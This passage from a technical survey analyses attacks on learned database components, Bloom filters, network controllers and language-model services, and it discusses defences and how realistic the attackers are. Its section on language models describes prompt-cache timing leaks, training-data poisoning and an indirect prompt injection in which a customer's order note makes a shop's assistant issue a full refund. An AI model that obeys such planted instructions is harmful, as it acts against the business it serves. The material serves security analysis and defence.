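A branch predictor is arguably a learned system, since it fits a small model to past outcomes. A cache is a weaker example, because it stores the data itself and usually follows a fixed rule about what to keep. *Learned Systems Security* says it is no coincidence that timing attacks have so often targeted these components. But programs also share them, and that may explain the attacks just as well as adaptation does. For example, the timing attack that recovered whole hidden rows from PostgreSQL didn't involve a component that adapts to past queries.

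The same survey also covers newer processor and memory components. It lists learned prefetchers, which load data before a program requests it, as exposed to every type of attack in the survey, although the researchers did not build one. They are less worried about models that manage memory inside a single program. No other user sends requests to such a model, so an outsider would have to disturb its training by using up shared resources, or observe the side effects of its decisions. The researchers say such attacks typically require detailed knowledge of the victim's software to succeed.

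### Networks that react to their traffic

In the 1960s, people made free long-distance calls with "blue boxes", which imitated the tones that controlled the telephone network. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. In *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (2019), Meier, Holterbach and colleagues warn that data-driven networks bring this problem back, because they use the traffic itself to decide how to handle it. They analysed attacks on three such systems, each of which lacks a different part of indirection.

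Blink redirects traffic when a path seems to have failed. It watches a sample of connections to each destination, for example 64, and looks for another path if half of them start resending packets. When a connection ends or goes quiet for two seconds, Blink replaces it in the sample. An attacker can open connections that never go quiet, so they stay in the sample once Blink has picked them. The chance that one of them occupies a given place in the sample is

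p = 1 − (1 − q)^(T/t)

where q is the attacker's share of the connections, t is the average time a legitimate connection stays in the sample, and T is the time between resets of the sample, 8.5 minutes by default. With q = 5.25 percent and t = 8.37 seconds, p is about 0.96 by the end. In simulations, the attacker held half of the sample after about 200 seconds. They could then resend packets on all of these connections and trigger a redirection.

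Blink follows a fixed rule and trains no model, so this attack provides no evidence about measured labels. It does show that translation gives a system little protection when the attacker can produce the exact signal the system looks for.

Pytheas improves video streaming by grouping similar viewers and using the experience of some to choose settings for the rest. Each viewer's device reports its own video quality, so hostile devices can report poor quality whatever they receive, in effect supplying false labels. Pytheas may then lower the quality for every viewer in their group. Meier and colleagues describe this attack but do not measure it.

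PCC, which controls how fast a computer sends data, gets its labels by trying slightly higher and lower speeds and measuring which works better. It then moves towards the better speed. Someone who controls part of the network path can drop packets so that both speeds seem equally good. PCC then repeats the experiment with larger changes, up to 5 percent in either direction, and never settles on a speed. The attacker affects the labels indirectly, by controlling what PCC measures. Similarly, an outsider who keeps a database server's disk busy changes the running times that an optimizer learns from.

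### A test with and without translation

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared direct and indirect interference with congestion controllers, the programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a busy network. They tested two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, along with others that follow rules written by people.

In the direct test, an adversarial program altered one of the controller's inputs, the shortest round-trip time recorded for a packet, by up to 50 percent. In the indirect test, the program could change only the capacity of the link, and the controller took its own measurements. The researchers trained the program to make the controller waste capacity. They also discouraged it from doing so merely by shortening the queue of waiting packets, since controllers normally give up some capacity to keep queues short.

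The table shows the percentage of the link's capacity that each controller used. For the indirect test, it compares randomly varying capacity with the most damaging of six adversarial patterns.

| Controller | Learned | Direct test, before → after | Indirect test, random → worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Yes | 81.4 → 73.7 | 95.6 → 83.5 |
| Canopy | Yes | 94.3 → 91.7 | 89.7 → 82.7 |
| BBR | No | 81.5 → 66.8 | Not tested |
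| Vegas | No | 70.9 → 60.3 | 65.2 → 48.4 |
| Cubic | No | Not tested | 94.5 → 75.7 |
| Illinois | No | Not tested | 98.7 → 80.3 |
| LP | No | Not tested | 85.6 → 56.0 |

All three controllers in both tests lost more in the indirect one, so translation did not protect them, although the two tests differ in strength. The direct test corrupted only one of several inputs, while the indirect test controlled the entire link, whose capacity could vary between 1 and 96 megabits per second. An ordinary user can take up capacity by sending traffic but cannot set it this precisely. Chen and colleagues present the indirect test as a model of difficult network conditions and do not assume a deliberate attacker.

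The adversarial program could also waste capacity without being designed for the controller it faced. For four of the six controllers, the pattern that wasted the most capacity was designed against a different controller. Cubic, for example, used 86.8 percent of the link under the pattern designed for it but only 75.7 percent under the one designed for Vegas. The pattern designed for Cubic caused much longer queues, however, so it was not a weaker attack in every respect.

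The learned controllers held up better than the conventional ones in both tests, so adding a model does not always make a system less robust. The researchers found that the learned controllers followed changes in capacity more precisely, while fixed rules limited how well the conventional ones could respond. LP, which did worst, is designed to back off early, and the adversarial patterns kept triggering that behaviour.

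The experiment included only two learned controllers, and the attacks did not change what they had learned, so it provides no evidence about poisoning. Each sender also runs its own controller, so, unlike in the shop database, one user's data does not end up in a model that serves another user.

### Learned Bloom filters

Bloom filters, compact structures that check whether an item might be in a set, are vulnerable even without a learned model. An ordinary filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0. Inserting an item sets the bits chosen by k hash functions to 1, and the filter reports an item as present if all of that item's bits are 1. An attacker who knows the hash functions can pick items that each set k new bits, so m/k insertions fill the filter. With 7 million bits and seven hash functions, that takes one million insertions.

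After that, the filter returns a positive result for every query and no longer saves the system any work. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) measured the effect in two widely used storage systems. As the filters' error rate rose, searches for absent items eventually took twice as long in LevelDB and eight times as long in RocksDB.

The learned version adds a second way in. The conventional backup filter checks only items that the model rejects, so a yes from the model is final. If the model wrongly accepts a share f_m of absent items and the backup filter a share f_b, the overall error rate is

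f_m + (1 − f_m) × f_b

With both rates at 1 percent, the total is about 2 percent. But if an attacker finds items that reliably fool the model, all of them get through, however good the backup filter is. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) mentions two ways to find such items. The attacker can slightly alter an item that the filter has already wrongly accepted, or change the features that the model uses, which might include an address's length if the filter stores web addresses.

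Companies already use these filters. According to Almashaqbeh and colleagues, the games company Roblox used them to cut the cost of certain data-processing jobs by 25 percent.

How much indirection an attacker faces depends on where the filter is used. If a spam-detection system uses it to recognize known senders, a spammer may learn the filter's answer from whether a message gets through. If a database uses it internally, a user would have to infer the answer from response times. In both cases, the attacker chooses the item, but the software extracts its features. The training labels record whether each item is in the set, so an attacker can influence them only by getting items added.

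Almashaqbeh and colleagues do not rely on any of this for protection. In their strictest test, the attacker chooses the stored set, can run the training procedure, and sees the filter's answer to each query. The attacker must then name a new item that the filter wrongly accepts. The filter passes if the attacker succeeds with probability at most ε, its claimed error rate.

In another version, the attacker may decline to name an item. A correct answer earns 1/ε, a wrong one costs 1/(1 − ε), and declining earns nothing. A random guess then has an expected profit of

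ε × 1/ε − (1 − ε) × 1/(1 − ε) = 0

so an attacker who makes a noticeable profit must have learned something about the filter. The researchers designed two learned filters and proved each secure under some of these tests, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Both use secret keys and build on a design in which the model sorts items among several backup filters.

These tests do not count an item that the attacker has already tried. In practice, an attacker who finds one mistake can exploit it repeatedly. The proofs also assume that queries never change the filter, so the filter cannot correct the mistake.

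*How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) tested this kind of repetition, though not on the two secure designs. The learned filters made more errors as the share of adversarial queries grew. Adaptive filters, which adjust after each false positive, had error rates up to 1,000 times lower. But the learned filters did no worse than stacked filters, which use a sample of past queries but no trained model. The weakness in this test was therefore that the filters could not correct a known mistake, which can also be true of non-learned filters.

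It is also unclear whether learned filters are worth the risk. When queries resembled the training data, Sabale and colleagues found that learned filters had error rates up to 100 times lower than other filters, but running the model made each query up to 10,000 times slower.

### Prompt caches and shared batches

A user of a language-model service has direct access to the model. They write its input, the prompt, and read its output. They have no direct access to another user's prompts, but both users may share the system that runs the model.

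One shared component is the prompt cache. A service may store the intermediate results of processing a long prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses them and starts its answer sooner. An attacker can guess how somebody else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response to check the guess. The attack relies on the difference between fast and slow cache accesses, as Spectre does.

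Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They sent a random prompt of 5,000 letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent from another account and timed how long the first piece of the answer took. For comparison, they timed prompts that nobody had sent before. They took 250 measurements of each kind and reported caching only if the two sets of times differed so much that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

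Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI, a model that turns text into numbers for searching did this, while the chat model shared its cache only within an organization. After they informed the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organizations. The results therefore describe the services as they were in 2024.

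For the models with shared caches, a customer could identify cached prompts from a single response time with an average precision of 0.71 to 0.90, where guessing would score about 0.5. But the attacker has to supply the prompt's opening text. In the audit, the researchers knew the first 4,750 letters because they had written them. A real attacker could more easily test for a standard document or template than for a private message.

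As in the attack on Bao, repeating the test may detect only the attacker's own first attempt.

A prompt cache stores exact results without training a model, so it is not a learned system. The attacker can query the language model directly, but this helps little because the answer is the same whether or not it came from the cache. Only the timing reveals anything about the victim, as in the attacks on databases.

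Services often process several users' requests together in a batch, which could give an attacker another way to affect a victim's request. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. If the service limits how much text each expert accepts per batch, an attacker could send enough text to one expert to reach its limit, so that the victim's text has to go to another expert or skip that step.

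The router is a learned component that distributes work, and the attacker cannot see the choices it makes for the victim. But those choices also determine which calculations produce the answer. Unlike a wrong prediction in a learned index, a crowded batch could therefore change the content of the victim's answer.

### Text that a model reads

Attackers can also reach a language model through documents. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to process customers' order notes. A customer writes a note telling the assistant to issue a full refund, and it does.

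Like the attacker in the shop database example, the customer can only insert data and may never see the model's output. The shop's software decides how the note reaches the model, but the words usually arrive intact, so translation offers little protection. The attack works on a finished model, so the customer doesn't need to affect any training labels. As with the blue boxes, instructions and ordinary content travel through the same channel.

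An attacker can poison a language model's training data by publishing web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them. Language models initially learn by predicting the next word of a text, so each word serves as the label for the words before it. The attacker therefore writes both the examples and the labels, unlike someone who poisons a cardinality estimator. The attacker may not know whether the developer will use the pages, but can often query the finished model to see whether the attack worked.

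In both cases, the model's output is the product, so a successful attack leads to a wrong answer or action. Nothing corrects the shop's assistant the way a search corrects a learned index's prediction, so the refund goes through unless the shop checks it separately.

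## Whether such attackers are realistic

In experiments, these attacks slowed databases, crashed them or revealed other users' data. Whether anyone would try them on a database in everyday use is a separate question. Schuster and colleagues expect that they might, because users who distrust one another often share the learned component. For such an attack to be a practical threat, five things have to be true:

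1. Someone hostile can insert data or send queries.
2. That person shares the learned component with the victim.
3. The component learns from what that person does.
4. The attack does more harm than the same account could do without the model.
5. The attacker gains something.

All five premises have to hold for the same database. If a company's employees share an estimator that learns from their queries, the second and third premises hold, but there is no threat unless an employee is hostile. Timing attacks need a different version of the third premise, since the model only has to learn from the victim.

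### Who can reach the data

Databases exist to accept rows and queries, so somebody always has access. In other AI systems, outsiders often have less access than researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, each of whom described one project. The training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6 percent of the projects and open to anyone in 6.6 percent. About a third of the projects let outsiders submit inputs and see the model's outputs, while a quarter allowed neither. Only 7.4 percent, or about 20 projects, accepted inputs but hid the outputs, the arrangement most like a learned system.

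These figures probably understate how much access people have to learned databases. The survey grouped clients with employees, so a shop with a paid account would not count as an outsider. Closed training data can also come from outside. Of the respondents who kept their training data closed, 10 percent took more than three quarters of it from public sources. And someone who runs a database with a learned index may not think of it as an AI project.

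Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get access through a database that several applications share or through a crowdsourced database such as OpenStreetMap. Two of their test datasets use OpenStreetMap coordinates as keys, so a volunteer who adds a place to the map also adds a key. To choose that key freely, the volunteer would have to invent a place, which other volunteers may notice and remove.

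How much an attacker can insert also matters. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, 13 changed 10 to 30 percent of the training data and the other three changed even more. Outside sources rarely supplied 10 to 30 percent of the survey respondents' data. They usually supplied either none of it or a large part. The same criticism applies to poisoning an index before construction, which typically takes 10 percent extra keys, but not to crashing ALEX with a few hundred insertions.

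Query limits also varied. About 16 percent of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, 5 percent allowed between 100 and 1,000, and another 16 percent set no limit. PACE needs 450 poison queries and many more for planning, which is more than many AI services would allow. But a paying database customer may run thousands of queries a day.

### Which products have learned components

Whether the second and third premises hold depends on the product. In 2023, Yang and colleagues wrote that shared databases were not yet using learned indexes. They mentioned a learned index built on Google's Bigtable, a storage system with many users, but described attacks on such shared systems as a possibility if those systems adopted learned indexes. By 2026, according to Sato and colleagues, databases and search engines had begun to adopt the PGM-index.

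Zhang and colleagues name three commercial systems as examples of models that learn from queries: Microsoft's SCOPE, Amazon Redshift's AutoWLM and Huawei's GaussDB. This is weaker evidence for their attack than it seems. AutoWLM manages workloads, for instance by deciding when queries run, so it is not the kind of component that PACE attacks. Microsoft uses SCOPE mainly for its own data processing, so a hostile user would probably have to be an insider. Industry has also not widely adopted learned cardinality estimators, according to Tian and to Leis and colleagues.

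| Product | Learned component | Learns from | One user could harm another if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Db2 | Row-count models for single tables | Stored rows, through queries that Db2 generates | Both keep rows in the same table |
| SQL Server | Corrections to row-count assumptions | Repeated queries | A correction for one user's query changes another user's plans |
| SCOPE, GaussDB | Row-count estimators, according to Zhang and colleagues | Executed queries | Both users' queries train the same model |
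| Redshift AutoWLM | Workload manager | Executed queries, according to Zhang and colleagues | Both users' queries train the same model |
| Manticore Search, Infinity | PGM-index | Stored rows | The operator puts both users' rows in one index |

None of this shows that a vendor's customers share a model. A cloud provider can host thousands of companies and train a separate model for each. But it has a reason to share one model among customers, because a new customer has no past queries to train on.

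Sharing is more likely inside one customer's database. In the running example, the company that hosts the shops would be the database vendor's customer. Even if the vendor keeps its customers' models separate, the shops still share whatever the database learns from their common table. With Manticore Search and Infinity, whoever installs the software decides whose data goes into each index.

### Whether the component keeps learning

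For learned indexes, the third premise holds when the database rebuilds the index, if not sooner. It is less certain for query-driven models. Zhang and colleagues argue that these models update themselves on newly executed queries, because machine-learning models in online systems usually need new data to stay accurate. That is reasonable, but a vendor could also train a model once on its own test queries and never update it. An attacker could then look for queries that the model handles badly, but could not make the model worse for other users.

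Even if a model retrains on users' queries, the attacker's share of them may be small. If a database receives 100,000 queries between updates, PACE's 450 would make up less than half a percent.

### Compared with simply overloading the database

Anyone who can run queries can slow a database without knowing anything about its models. Suppose an attacker whose shop has a million orders asks the database to compare every order with every other. That makes a trillion pairs, which would keep a processor core busy for almost three hours at 100 million pairs per second.

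The best objection to much of the research is that its attackers are unrealistic. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris ask of each published attack whether the attacker has an easier way to achieve the same goal. For example, researchers have shown how to alter a medical scan so that a model makes the wrong diagnosis, but somebody with that much access could more easily change the patient's record. They also argue that an attacker who has to modify a lot of data to poison a model should probably put the effort into something else. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay first published in 2020, similarly predicts that most attacks on machine learning systems will exploit flaws in the ordinary software around the model, just as attackers usually bypass encryption instead of breaking it.

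But overload has disadvantages for the attacker. The harm stops when an administrator cancels the query, and a three-hour query is easy to trace to an account. Many databases also let administrators limit how long a query may run. A poisoned model can keep choosing slow plans for the victim's own queries after the attacker has left. The same essay acknowledges that attacks through a model's normal inputs are much safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer.

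A rough calculation shows when poisoning would be worth the trouble. Let C be the database time that the attacker uses, D the extra time the victim's queries take on each run, and n the number of runs before retraining repairs the model. If a second of overload costs the victim at most one second, poisoning does more harm for the same use of the database when

n × D > C

In PACE's main example, the attack added 1,852 seconds to one run of the test queries. If planning and poisoning used an hour of database time, two runs would add more time than the attacker used. If other users' queries diluted the poison to a tenth of its effect, it would take 20 runs. A victim who runs those queries once a day would reach 20 runs only if the model stayed unchanged for almost three weeks.

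A fair experiment would need three comparisons. The first would give the attacker the same budget to spend on plain overload, to test whether the model is a better target. The second would run the same attack against a conventional version of the system, to test whether it does as much damage there. The third would insert the same number of random keys, or run the same number of random queries, to separate the effect of careful planning from that of volume.

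The published experiments include only some of these. Most have some control for volume, but only Sato and colleagues' work on the PGM-index clearly adds a conventional baseline. None includes the comparison with plain overload.

"The same budget" is also hard to define. In 2021, contestants in a security competition had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Counting queries therefore leaves out the attacker's time and skill. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

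With the evidence available, the attacks differ a lot on the fourth premise:

- **Crashing ALEX** passes easily. A limit on query time would not stop a few hundred quick insertions, and a B-tree could store the same keys without trouble.
- **Poisoning a PGM-index before construction** mostly fails. The company would be no worse off than with a B+-tree. The exception is a company that had already counted on the extra speed and bought smaller servers.
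- **PACE** could pass if the model retrains rarely and the attacker's queries make up much of the update.
- **Timing a learned index** adds little if the database also leaks whole hidden rows, as PostgreSQL did. Timing Bao could still reveal other people's past queries.

### What an attacker would gain

Zhang and colleagues describe two people with a reason to use PACE. One is an employee who has been given notice and wants revenge. The employee has permission only to read data, not delete it, so they poison the estimator by running queries.

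The motive is believable. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had seen. One reported that employees at a partner company, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Those employees only had to label badly, whereas the employee in the PACE scenario would have to train several models before losing access.

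They would also have easier options. Someone who can read the company's data can copy and leak it, which could do far more damage than slow queries. PACE's advantage is that a slow database does not look like sabotage, so the employee might escape blame. Even that is uncertain, because the database has to record the poison queries to learn from them, and may also log who ran them.

The other attacker is a cloud vendor that rents a database from a competitor and poisons it to damage the competitor's reputation. If the rented database has its own model, the attack slows down only that database. The vendor could publish the poor results as a benchmark, but it could also get poor results without an attack by choosing an unfavourable workload. The attack can harm the competitor's other customers only if their databases share a model with the rented one. A large company would also risk a lawsuit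 and damage to its own reputation if anyone found out.

The attacker in the shop database has a more direct motive, since slowing a rival shop during a sale could win over some of its customers. Unless the attacker's own shop ran on another server, the attacker would need a precise attack such as PACE, because a crash would affect both shops.

A shop might benefit more from information about a rival, such as how many orders it receives or which products it keeps looking up. Timing attacks do no visible damage, so the victim has little reason to investigate. However, the information researchers have obtained by timing Bao and the PGM-index is still too vague to have much commercial value.

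The most realistic attacker is probably someone with an ordinary or disposable account who wants to take down a shared service and can do so with a few simple insertions. Yang and colleagues list denial of service among the possible motives, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that real attackers choose the easiest method that works. Evidence that attackers avoid complicated mathematics counts against PACE, but inserting the same key 700 times requires no mathematics. This scenario still lacks a widely used shared database with an index as fragile as ALEX.

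### Reported incidents

No attacks on learned indexes or learned cardinality estimators are known outside research. The papers on these attacks rely on hypothetical scenarios, and broader reviews of attacks on machine learning have found few real cases.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm caused by AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's deep-learning detector, which had about 9,000 uncertain cases in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

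Raff and colleagues looked for real poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the model and found none. They treat the probability of poisoning as close to zero, but this is their judgement, not a measured rate. They also excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write racist posts. Those users did not face indirection, since they could read everything Tay wrote, but they did poison a system that learned from ordinary use.

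In the 2022 survey, 17 percent of the practitioners said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of the 139 described an attack on a model, and two of those five doubted that the attack was intentional. Two of the five cases were poisoning. One was the case of the sabotaged labels, and the other was a vague report of systems retrained to give false outputs.

The lack of incidents is weak evidence that learned databases are safe, because few of them are in use and a slow database has many innocent explanations. One respondent described a malware detector that got worse after retraining because a single family of malware dominated the new data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. An administrator could just as easily mistake an attack on ALEX for an ordinary slowdown, since genuine keys that arrive in sorted order can also slow it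 considerably.

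## Defences and what each one costs

Even before an attack is confirmed, the owner of a learned database can hide more of the model from users, restrict what the model learns from them, limit the damage from bad predictions, or try to catch the attacker. Nearly all of these defences use up some of the time or memory that the model saves.

### Hiding the model's estimates

The defence with the least overhead is to stop ordinary users from running EXPLAIN, or to show them the plan without the estimated row counts, since neither slows any query. This would probably weaken PACE, which trains its surrogate on those estimates. PIPA, the attack on index advisors, became unreliable when the attacker could not see the advisor's recommendations.

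Hiding the optimizer's row estimates also makes slow queries harder for honest users to diagnose. A developer whose query takes half a minute runs EXPLAIN to find out whether the optimizer estimated 20 rows when the query produced 20,000. As a compromise, the database could round every estimate to the nearest power of ten. The developer would still notice an error that large, and the attacker would get much less precise information about the model.

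Hiding the estimates does nothing against an attacker who knows the data. Li and colleagues planned their attack from true row counts, without looking at any estimates. Even with the estimates hidden, response times still change when the optimizer switches plans.

### Hiding response times

A database could hide its timing by delaying every answer until the slowest possible query would have finished. Suppose 99 percent of queries take 12 milliseconds and 1 percent take 400, for an average of about 16. Delaying every answer to 400 milliseconds makes the average wait about 25 times as long, and users can no longer tell whether the optimizer chose a good plan.

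Some of the benefit remains, because the processor can work on other requests while a finished answer is held back, and a learned index still takes up less memory than a B+-tree. But a company that adopted the model for faster answers would have no reason to keep it.

A milder defence is to round each response time up to the next power of two, so that 12 milliseconds become 16 and 400 become 512. No answer then takes more than twice as long. This hides most small differences in response time, but not the difference between a good query plan and a bad one. An attacker could also add work to a query until it finishes just before a rounding boundary, where even a tiny extra delay sometimes doubles the rounded time.

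Random delays make the attacker take more measurements. The number needed grows with the square of the noise, so ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many lookups. In the earlier example with lookup times 50 nanoseconds apart, random delays with a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds would raise the number of lookups from 6,400 to about 64 million.

But a delay can only be positive, so delays that vary this much also add about 0.1 milliseconds on average if they follow an exponential distribution. That is over a hundred times as long as a lookup in a PGM-index. Adding one delay per query instead of one per lookup would slow the system far less, but then the attacker could put 100,000 lookups into a single query. The gap would grow to 5 milliseconds, and the noise would barely hide it.

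### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a result. Adding or removing the record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy setting and a smaller value means more privacy. A developer can train a model this way by capping each example's influence and adding random noise.

In the earlier example attack on Bao, training on the victim's query made option B ten times as likely. With ε = 0.1, it could make option B at most about 1.1 times as likely. If option B appeared 2 percent of the time without the query, it could appear at most about 2.2 percent of the time with it, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from seeing it.

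The protection weakens if the victim repeats the query. With 20 copies in the training batch, the permitted factor rises to e², or about 7.4. To provide this privacy, the optimizer must also learn very little from any query that appears only a few times, even one that took an hour to run. The resulting loss in performance depends on how much the optimizer would otherwise gain from rare queries.

Making a learned index's model private does not make its response times private, because the database corrects each prediction by searching the real keys, and the length of that search depends on where those keys are. The usual privacy guarantee also covers one record at a time, whereas the timing attack on the PGM-index reveals something about the distribution of all the other keys.

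Protecting a whole shop takes far more noise than protecting a single key. To count the keys below some value with ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 if the guarantee covers one key, and about 140,000 if it covers all the keys of a shop that has 10,000. An exponential search would need about 17 doublings, and about as many halvings, to correct a prediction that far off.

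Learned Bloom filters may suit the method better. Tirmazi designed versions that satisfy differential privacy.

### Noise that raises every forecast

Li and colleagues took inspiration from differential privacy for one of their two countermeasures, which adds noise to a cardinality estimator's forecasts:

noisy forecast = forecast + |α × η|

η is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the estimator's forecasts, and α sets the strength of the noise. With a suitable α, the noise reduced the average Q-error after the attack by up to three orders of magnitude. The best α differed between datasets and between estimators. With α above 1, the noise caused larger errors than the attack.

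They describe the noise as a way to obscure the data's distribution, but their attack never reads the forecasts, so the noise hides nothing from it. A simpler explanation for why the noise helps is that it is always positive. The attack does most of its damage by making the estimator forecast almost no rows, and the noise raises those forecasts.

Suppose the noise adds 1,000 rows to a forecast. If a query matches 100,000 rows but has a forecast of zero, its Q-error falls from about 100,000 to about 100. If a query matches 10 rows and has a perfect forecast, its Q-error rises from 1 to about 92. The defence therefore makes forecasts less accurate for small queries in order to improve them for large queries that were badly underestimated, and a fixed minimum forecast might do much the same. An attacker who knew about the defence could aim for overestimates instead, which the noise would make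 worse, though causing them takes many more rows.

### One model per user

If leakage is inherent in a shared model, as Schuster and colleagues conclude, the thorough remedy is to give each shop its own index and estimator, trained only on that shop's orders and queries. The attacker then cannot poison the victim's model, and the attacker's response times no longer depend on a model trained on the victim's data.

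The main drawback is a shortage of training data. PACE attacked estimators trained on 10,000 queries. A shop that sends 200 queries a day would need 50 days to collect that many, and a new shop would start with none. Queries across shops also take more computation. To find every order above 100,000, the hosting company has to search a thousand small indexes instead of one.

Separate models on the same machine still share its memory, disk and processor, so a shop that crashes its own ALEX index by inserting duplicates could also crash the server. Conventional components can leak information too, as the timing attack on PostgreSQL's access rules showed.

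A compromise is a shared model that the vendor trains on data it generates itself, with a small correction for each shop. Attackers could spoil only their own correction. The shared model would be trained without data from real shops, so it would probably be less accurate than one trained on everyone's queries.

### Checking a new model before using it

The database can test the retrained model instead of restricting the training data. It compares the new model with the old one on a stored set of test queries and uses the new one only if it does at least as well.

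PACE's damage should be easy to see in such a test, provided the test includes the victim's queries and uses a suitable measure. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the mean Q-error on the target queries rose from 11 to 2,658. If those queries make up 1 percent of the test set and the other forecasts stay the same, the overall mean rises from 11 to about 37, which an administrator would notice, but the median hardly moves. Testing each shop's queries separately would avoid this problem.

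A test that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss gradual damage. If the database accepts any model whose error is at most 10 percent higher than the last one's, the error can grow tenfold in about 24 updates. The test should also compare each new model with a fixed older one.

Testing takes machine time, because the true row counts change as shops add orders and the database has to run the test queries again. It should also time the queries, since Q-error predicts slow plans poorly. In PACE's example, the multi-table queries took 560 seconds even before the attack.

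Rejecting a new model also has a drawback, because the old one stays in use and becomes outdated. An attacker who can make every new model fail the test keeps the database relying on old information, as the attack by Li and colleagues requires.

The check takes less work for an index advisor, because many databases can estimate a workload's cost with an index that does not exist yet. In PIPA's opening example, the poisoned advisor's choices raised the cost of the normal workload by 20 percent. A database that first compared those choices with its existing indexes could have kept the existing ones.

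### Why filters fail on a learned index

The usual defence against poisoned training data is to find the suspicious examples and remove them. An outlier filter removes points far from the rest. Robust regression often fits a line, drops the points that fit worst, and fits again. This can work in ordinary regression because a false label tends to lie far from the line the true labels follow.

In a learned index, all the labels are true and the harmful keys need not stand out. Sato and colleagues proved that, for a single line, some optimal set of poison keys always sits next to legitimate keys, so an attacker can avoid isolated keys without weakening the attack. Their attack also stays between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, so a check for extreme values would not catch it.

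Trimming can fail badly, as their seven-key example shows. After the attack, the best-fit line misses the inserted keys, 33 and 34, by less than 0.5, but misses the legitimate keys 1, 32 and 39 by 1.26. Robust regression would therefore drop those three legitimate keys and keep the inserted ones.

Even a perfect filter may not help, because the database still has to store the keys that the filter rejects. As long as 33 and 34 stay in the array, 37 and 39 sit two slots further along than before.

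| What the database does | Largest error on the seven legitimate keys |
|---|---|
| Fits the line to all nine keys | 1.26 |
| Drops the three worst-fitting keys from the fit | 2.50 |
| Drops 33 and 34 from the fit but uses the true positions | 1.26 |
| Drops 33 and 34 and fits the old positions | 2.61 |
| Moves 33 and 34 to a separate structure | 0.61 |

Leaving the poison keys out of the fit does not help here, because the three legitimate keys alone force an error of 1.26. To restore the original line, the database has to move the poison keys to a separate structure. It then has to maintain both structures and sometimes search both, and it still has to work out which keys to move.

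A filter could look for long runs of consecutive numbers, which the attack on the PGM-index uses. Many shops number their orders consecutively, so the filter would also flag legitimate data. Where such runs are rare, it might catch the published attack, but an attacker who knew about the filter could leave gaps in the runs and still do somewhat less damage.

The database could also insert the harmful keys itself before an attacker does. The attacker could no longer use those keys, and further poison keys would probably enlarge the index by a smaller factor, but only because the index would already be larger. On the evenly spaced YCSB keys, this defence would make the index up to 120 times larger from the first day onward, even if no attacker ever came.

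### Filtering queries and limiting each account's share

A query-driven estimator can exclude training examples more easily than an index can, because the database can still answer a query left out of the training set. The estimators that PACE attacked already drop queries that match no rows. The database could also leave out queries unlike any in its log.

New behaviour looks unusual even when it is legitimate. When a shop starts its first big sale, its queries change, and the new queries are the most important ones for the model to learn from. If the filter removes them, forecasts stay poor until the administrator steps in.

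A database can cap each account's share of the training data instead of judging individual queries. If it trains on 10,000 queries and takes at most 1 percent from any account, an attacker with one account can supply only 100, fewer than the 450 in PACE's main tests. An attacker with five accounts could supply all 450. The cap would also make the model fit a large customer's queries less well, because a shop that sends 30 percent of the queries would supply only 1 percent of the training examples.

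### What a guarantee protects

A worst-case guarantee limits how slow or large a component can become, whatever data it receives. It needs no judgement about who is hostile. Let L be the cost of an operation in the learned system, C its cost in the conventional one, and B the guaranteed limit:

benefit = C − L, with L ≤ B

The guarantee keeps the benefit from falling below C − B. If B equals C, the learned system is never worse than the conventional one, but an attacker can still reduce the benefit to zero. Guaranteeing some benefit on all data would require B to be smaller than C. The learned structure would then have to beat the conventional one even on the most irregular keys, although its advantage comes from regular ones.

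Sato and colleagues argue that the PGM-index has a proven worst-case advantage over conventional B+-trees, but people choose it because it usually does far better than that. On YCSB, it was over a thousand times smaller than the B+-tree before the attack and 13 times smaller afterwards. On the Amzn dataset, its lookups were clearly faster than the B+-tree's before the attack and about as fast afterwards. The attack broke no guarantee in either case, but a company that had bought fewer servers because of the faster lookups would still be short of capacity.

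A company can use the upper bound that Sato and colleagues calculate to plan how much memory to set aside. They also suggest using their poison keys as a stress test. The company could run the attack on a copy of its data, which takes hours, and time the lookups before deciding how many servers to buy.

Sato and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that the PGM-index is designed to use as few segments as possible, and they call for designs that take robustness into account. A more robust index would probably need more segments on clean data.

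### Memory caps and fallbacks

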